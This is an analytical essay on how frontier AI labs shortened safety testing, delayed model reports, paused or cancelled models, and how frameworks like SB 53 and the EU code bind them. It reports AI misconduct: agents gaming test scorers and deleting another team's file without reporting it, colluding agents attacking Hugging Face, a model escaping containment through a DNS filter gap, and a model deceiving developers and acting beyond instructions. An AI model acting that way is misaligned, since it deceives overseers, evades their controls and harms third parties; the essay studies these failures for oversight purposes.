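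In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, cites eight people familiar with the matter and adds that the company was also devoting fewer resources to testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. They were testing o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time.

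The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline somewhat, because in 2022 OpenAI was still working out how to test for many of these dangers and could reuse some of that work later. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months, which means that a tester with a week would have missed them.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones.

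Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The public could use the model in the meantime, so calling it experimental did not reduce the need for information. OpenAI also relied on a label when it released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

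xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, and researchers at rival labs publicly criticised it. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor, since a lab may finish its tests before release and then take weeks to write them up. But outsiders can't tell whether the lab did this or was still testing after customers had the model. By the time they can read the results, their criticism can no longer influence the release.

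### What automation can speed up

OpenAI's reply about automated testing is partly right. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000 and its testers can run 300 tasks a day, they have a 45% chance of seeing the problem in two days and an 88% chance in seven. If automation lets them run 3,000 tasks a day, the chance of seeing it in two days rises to more than 99%. A lab with enough chips can therefore shorten this kind of test without weakening it.

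Automation helps less when each step depends on the one before. A human red teamer, for example, bases each attack on the model's last answer. At three rounds a day, a 20-round test would take about a week, however many chips the lab has. Automated attackers, which OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, can shorten each round, but people still have to work out what a surprising result means and whether a fix has worked. A lab that finds a serious problem two days before its release date has little time to do either.

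Some problems also take longer to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions the behaviour of large groups of agents, very long tasks and models with a memory. This suggests testing periods may need to lengthen as models improve, the opposite of what the Financial Times reported.

Engineers repairing a weak model may deliver a new version every few days. Automated tests can cover each one, but a person who has spent a week learning how to break one version may have to start again on the next. The time saved by automation is a real gain only if the lab leaves some of it for human testers at the end.

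### Outside testing and system cards in 2026

Testing times still vary widely. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from system cards and evaluators' reports. METR evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks in the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks that November. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

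These figures come from different evaluators with different tasks, so they may not show a steady decline. METR measures how well a model works on its own, which can require long experiments, while SecureBio may need less time for its tests. Labs also use several testers at once. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft isn't independent of OpenAI because it is a major investor in the company.

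In some cases, labs now publish safety findings sooner. OpenAI published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, with a link to a full system card, on the day it released the model, 3 September 2026. It reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes misconduct harder to spot. Meta and Google also published detailed reports on their 2026 flagships, though Meta's report on Muse Spark was dated 20 days after the launch.

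Longer reports aren't necessarily easier to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that a model may score well on an alignment test because it learned to game the test during training. She wants labs and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their claims, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Labs would resist some of this to protect trade secrets, and she accepts that investigators will have to leave out some details.

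Outside evaluators may also get access to models earlier, before training ends. METR wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that tests on a finished model can provide only limited assurance, and that testing during development might be important. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to allow this in September 2026, but named no partner and set no terms of access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it mostly delays bad news if the finding is that the testing itself was rushed.

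On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. That access matters when a training run disappoints, because an assessor who receives only models and test results can tell whether a model is dangerous, but might not learn that it had missed its target and that a manager had then shortened the testing.

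### Did weak models get less testing?

The table lists the troubled cases above, the releases that followed known shortfalls, and GPT-6 Astra for comparison. "None reported" means only that no shortfall became public.

| Model | Shortfall against plans | Testing and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | None reported | Main risk tests in about a week; system card after 87 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Yes | Seven days for METR; system card on release day |
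| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None reported | Model card after about three weeks |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Yes | Model card without test results |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None reported | No system card |
| o3, April 2025 | None reported | Less than a week for some testers |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None reported | Model card after six weeks |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Yes, if it was Avocado | Detailed report, dated 20 days after launch |
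| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None reported | Overview and system card on release day |

Labs hurry safety tests and delay reports even when a training run hasn't disappointed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 were all among the best models when released. Accounts of GPT-4o and o3 emphasise competition. GPT-4o came out just before Google's conference, and City AM attributed the shorter tests in 2025 to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. Trout treats the race for market share as a cause of carelessness separate from financial distress, and these cases fit that explanation better than they fit a response to failure.

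Listing strong models with hurried tests can't show that weak runs have no effect, because such problems could still be more common among weak models. All three models with a known shortfall had some weakness in their testing or reporting. If 30 other frontier models came out in the same period and five had such problems, the rate would be 17% for those 30 and 100% for the three weak models. That comparison would be unfair, because people look more closely at the testing of a model that has already attracted bad publicity, and the weaknesses differ in seriousness. For example, GPT-4.5's system card was on time, and Muse Spark's report was far more detailed than Llama 4's.

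The best comparison is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because OpenAI gave METR access to both before release. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, which had disappointed, and three weeks with GPT-5. This difference is consistent with OpenAI shortening outside testing because a run was weak. But a shorter test may have been reasonable, since OpenAI already knew that GPT-4.5 was worse than o1 on most tests for dangerous abilities. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, and placed its abilities between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI and METR may also have learned to work together better by the time METR tested GPT-5. Two releases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

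### Gray Swan's measurements of cheating

Most public information about models' safety comes from their developers. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 sets of tests. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

The tracker's test for reward hacking measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each of nine models cheated.

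| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two worst models come from companies that had been struggling to keep up. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, while its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and xAI had spent the year rebuilding. Falling behind may have made both companies careless, but this pattern doesn't establish that it did.

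The difference between Google's own models is a reason for caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later in the autumn. The gap between them is 55 points, compared with 7 points between Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google may have become more careful once it had caught up, but Flash models are also smaller, Google built 3.8 Flash within three weeks of its predecessor, and agents had repeatedly refined it in automated loops. Any of these might have encouraged cheating, and a company that was ahead could have done the same things.

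Anthropic wasn't trailing, but its score also changed a lot between models, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's low scores may have another cause. In July, about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity test. Agents in the same test also broke out and attacked Hugging Face. This public safety failure gave OpenAI a strong reason to train its next models not to cheat, whatever its position in the race.

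xAI's score fits an explanation based on its general attitude to limits, which were loose even when its models were competitive. Without scores for Grok models from before xAI fell behind, nobody can tell whether its cheating rate went up.

The ranking also changes with the danger being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. If Google had become careless about safety in general, its models would probably have done badly on this test too.

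Gray Swan's figures are also uncertain because they come from only 25 scenarios. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, but the gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for the public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest that it manages under a written policy.

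Other evaluators define cheating differently, so their results can't simply be added to Gray Swan's. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if the model goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses another AI model to read the tested model's reasoning and actions. Since this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

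The tracker measures how a model behaves after release, not how long the developer tested it. A lab could find in two months of testing that its model cheats and release it anyway, and a model tested for only two days could happen to behave well. To study weak runs, researchers would have to follow each lab's scores over several years and compare them with what happened during training.

### A better record

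A table of runs, release decisions, testing times and publication dates across all the leading labs would provide a much better test. It needs to include runs that led to no release, because a list of released models would omit Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro, which are among the clearest disappointments. If labs hold back their worst models and test the rest normally, such a list would make weak models look better tested than they are. It would also miss cancellation, the safest response a lab can make.

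| Entry for each run | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Capability target, recorded before the run | Whether the model fell short of the lab's own plan |
| Date the lab learned the result | Whether the testing plan changed before or after the bad news |
| Decision to release, delay, rename or cancel | Whether the lab gave in to pressure to release |
| Rivals' releases in the previous month | Whether competition explains the timing |
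| Planned and actual testing days, in-house and outside | Whether the lab shortened its tests |
| Days from release to the safety report | Whether the public got the results in time |

Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a testing day. For GPT-5, miclchen's timeline shows that METR received its first checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during training) on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. From the first checkpoint, that is 28 days to the release or 22 to the preliminary results. METR may have had much less time with the exact version that customers received.

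Annawang proposes a cleaner definition. A lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. Any further training changes the fingerprint, so the auditor can tell whether the tested model is the one the lab uses. The lab could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing its hash. This waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would also cover a large model that a lab never sells but uses to teach smaller ones.

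However, the proposed rule would cover a new family of models only once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A disappointing model might not meet that threshold, and its developer could then start using it immediately. The dataset should therefore include every large run, however capable the resulting model is.

With enough entries, researchers could separate weak runs from competition by sorting releases into four groups. The averages below are invented.

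| | No rival release in the previous month | Rival release in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| Model met its target | 20 testing days | 12 testing days |
| Model missed its target | 18 testing days | 11 testing days |

In this example, a rival's release shortens testing by seven or eight days, while missing the target shortens it by one or two. If the figures in the bottom row were 10 and 4 instead, missing the target would matter more than a rival's release. Researchers would also have to compare models of similar ability, because a lab may reasonably spend less time testing a model that can do less harm.

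Cases for the bottom row would accumulate slowly. If labs released 30 frontier models a year and three missed their targets, collecting 12 cases would take four years, and one careless lab could account for most of them. Researchers could start sooner by comparing each model's planned and actual testing days, since a cut from 20 days to 8 is informative even without data from other models.

The outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI could confidentially record the lab's targets and testing plans, if their agreements allow them to see both, and release the combined results later. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against assuming that access to a company is enough. Assessors would need to collect the target and testing plan before a run begins, because if they arrived after a disappointing result, they would have to rely on the lab's recollection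 of both.

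## Runs stopped for safety reasons, and the rules on stopping

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, postponed a run and cancelled a release for safety reasons. No public evidence suggests that any of the models involved had missed its capability target. These cases show how labs handle a safety problem when they aren't also trying to fix a disappointing run, and how much their written rules influenced the decision to stop.

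### Astra in August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

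Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. But that rule does not seem to have caused the two-week pause, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as a response to the Hugging Face attack. The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to pause only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

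By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The model scored 100% on a test that required it to build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and, in a separate assessment, went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system.

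OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitors that could stop it mid-task. When people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set a trap for the models, using the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without the usual safeguards, Sol targeted the surrounding computer systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

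UK AISI's results were less encouraging. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites the institute's finding that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The delay evidently helped with the problems OpenAI tested for, but it is less clear that Astra was safer overall than its predecessors.

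### The halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to reach an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

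Under a procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. If the alert on 20 September was of that kind, the run continued about two hours longer than it should have. OpenAI's models were doing very well at the time, so this is an example of a rule on stopping that failed for reasons other than a disappointing run.

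OpenAI announced a wider halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The halt covered training, evaluations and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the halt to the escape. OpenAI also gave up training the escaped model and planned a new run with better alignment training.

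On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, so the halt lasted at most about a month. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier models could no longer reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers, and that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

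### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This was a safety failure in a model that, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, was as capable as planned.

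OpenAI probably lost much less from the cancellation than it would have from a failed run. Jackson reports that the company will use the same pretrained model for later versions of GPT-6, so it probably kept most of what it had paid for. It also already had a strong new product, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. A lab whose newest model is a year old would lose much more by cancelling the next one.

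By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. If it came from the same pretrained model as GPT-6.1, new post-training can correct at least some bad conduct within weeks. That is uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the two share a pretrained model, and GPT-6.1 has no public score on the same tests.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

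In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had temporarily paused some advanced training.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

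Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. One likely reason is that labs keep using their researchers and chips when they postpone a large run. Anthropic, for example, is continuing smaller-scale research. The estimate doesn't cover how much Anthropic's safety staff will achieve before January.

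If Anthropic itself loses only a few days, the delay also needs only a small safety benefit to justify it. In Gan's race model, a lab level with two rivals should accept a six-week delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by about 11%. For a delay of two and a half days, the required reduction is only 0.7%.

### Can only leading labs afford to stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest public models in 2026. These accounts include no comparable halt in training at Google, Meta or xAI, although Axios reported in August that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. This is some evidence that labs near the front find it easier to stop. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader may wait while the follower develops at full speed. It fits Gan's model less well, because in that model the closest rivals hurry the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic were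 close rivals.

Leading labs may stop runs more often partly because their models are more dangerous, and so more likely to trigger the rules on stopping. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, depends on what a model can do, so a weak model is unlikely to reach it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because a weak model can be deceptive too. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs, yet Google and xAI had released them. Trailing labs may tolerate worse behaviour, but Gray Swan didn't publish its results until December, and we don't know what the companies' own tests had found.

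It is also hard to judge how much the leaders lose. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no total. Jackson expected the cancellation of GPT-6.1 to hurt OpenAI because it came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. However, the workloads in OpenAI's August figures used only about 2% fewer chips after the restriction on Astra.

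Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's two halts in training. Between 20 and 25 September, the company had to deal with an escaped model and several embarrassing disclosures. Its competitive position hardly changed over those days, so a strong position can't explain when it stopped. Incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well, if Amodei's account is right.

Other motives may have mattered too:

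- Both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings. A listing gives a lab a reason to release products, but also a reason to avoid another attack by its agents while investors are deciding whether to buy. Jackson doubts that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 for publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.
- Governments were paying attention. The US Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay. But President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not giving in to an order from the president.
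- OpenAI risked losing more staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

The most plausible explanation is that incidents and bad test results prompted OpenAI to stop, and its strong products made it easier to do so. None of these cases shows what the company would have done with a model that was both unsafe and disappointing.

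### Should companies make this decision alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and taken weeks to tell Australian officials that an agent had accessed government medical data. It also profits from having the best model on the market. Jackson argues that even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, trailing companies have strong incentives to release models despite safety concerns. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

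If the company and the government both had to give approval, outside review could add stops without removing any. But governments may be no more cautious than the labs, and an administration opposed to slowing down might have approved GPT-6.1. A more serious problem is that the regulator might depend on the lab for its evidence, as the FAA did on Boeing.

The federal review being developed in August was voluntary, and Axios reported that the review's framework did not define key terms, including what counts as a state-of-the-art model. Labs could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but that carries legal risks. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

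Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means labs taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. A disappointing run gives a lab more reason to hurry, so a binding rule would matter more then.

### What the labs' frameworks require

The table gives a short answer for each set of rules, and the reasons follow.

| Rules | Would they bind a lab with a weak model and a deadline? | Who would know if it broke them? |
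|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, if the model is dangerous in a listed area | Staff and the board; outsiders mainly through OpenAI's own reports |
| Anthropic's framework | Its promise to delay probably would not apply | Staff, and readers of its risk reports |
| Google's framework | Yes at a danger threshold, but perhaps not if rivals do less | Staff, and readers of its safety reports |
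| California's SB 53 | It must follow its own published framework, which it can change | State officials, if a report or an employee reveals the breach |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it has signed | The EU's AI Office, from the reports it receives |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones. These levels don't depend on how a model compares with its rivals or with its developer's plans, so a disappointing model that is still good at biology, as Muse Spark was, would need the same safeguards as a successful one.

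The framework has no category for deception. OpenAI treated good alignment as a required safeguard for Astra because a model so good at hacking could do great damage on its own. The framework might not have required OpenAI to hold back a much weaker model with GPT-6.1's faults. The company's leaders make the decision after advice from an internal safety group, but a board committee can overrule them.

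OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

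Google's condition is looser because it does not require a rival to have released a dangerous model first. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. After a disappointing run, the company might no longer consider itself ahead, in which case the promise would not apply.

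The clauses in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks could also favour a lab that has fallen behind, because it can often point to a rival that has already released a model with the same dangerous ability. A leader with a new dangerous ability can't. The usual defence is that one more unsafe model adds little to a danger that already exists. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further unsafe model adds one percentage point. If five labs each release one on this reasoning, the chance rises to 15%.

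OpenAI is changing its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at every stage, including containment during research and alignment tests for internal use. A bad result on those tests can block all internal use of Astra and similar models. If this rule applied to all large models, it would also cover a weak model that behaves badly.

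### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later post-training, and places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Because the threshold is based on compute rather than ability, a large but disappointing model is still covered even if its developer says it is "not a frontier model", as OpenAI said of GPT-4.5. But some expensive runs may fall below the threshold. Behemoth's pretraining used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, about half the required amount.

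A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. A covered developer that published that summary six weeks late, as xAI did with Grok 4's model card in 2025, would now be breaking the law.

SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger at which a lab must stop. A lab under pressure could loosen its own threshold, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore make the change, release the model a week later and only then explain why.

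State officials would learn about some problems. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But behaviour in tests designed to draw out such deception doesn't count, so GPT-6.1's test results would probably be excluded. The September escape might not count either, since slipping through a faulty filter isn't necessarily deception.

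The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. These employees may be the only people who could tell the state that managers cut a test short to meet a deadline. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run, so the fine alone would not deter a lab that badly wanted to release its model.

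### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a duty to stop. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

The safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations could do so. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using such a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise they must reduce the risks, for example by restricting the model or not releasing it. They can't skip this to meet a deadline, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

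The code could also make lighter testing easier to justify after a disappointing run. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which a disappointing model is more likely to meet. The developer must also have no reason to think differences in the model's behaviour make it more dangerous, which should exclude a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1.

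Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, so officials could notice a missing test or a changed threshold even if the public could not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is more than many training runs cost.

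The Act largely leaves out models that a developer uses only for its own research. A lab that kept a disappointing model to train smaller ones would probably have to report to the EU on the smaller models it released, but not separately on the original. SB 53 goes further, because the summaries that large developers send to California cover internal use.
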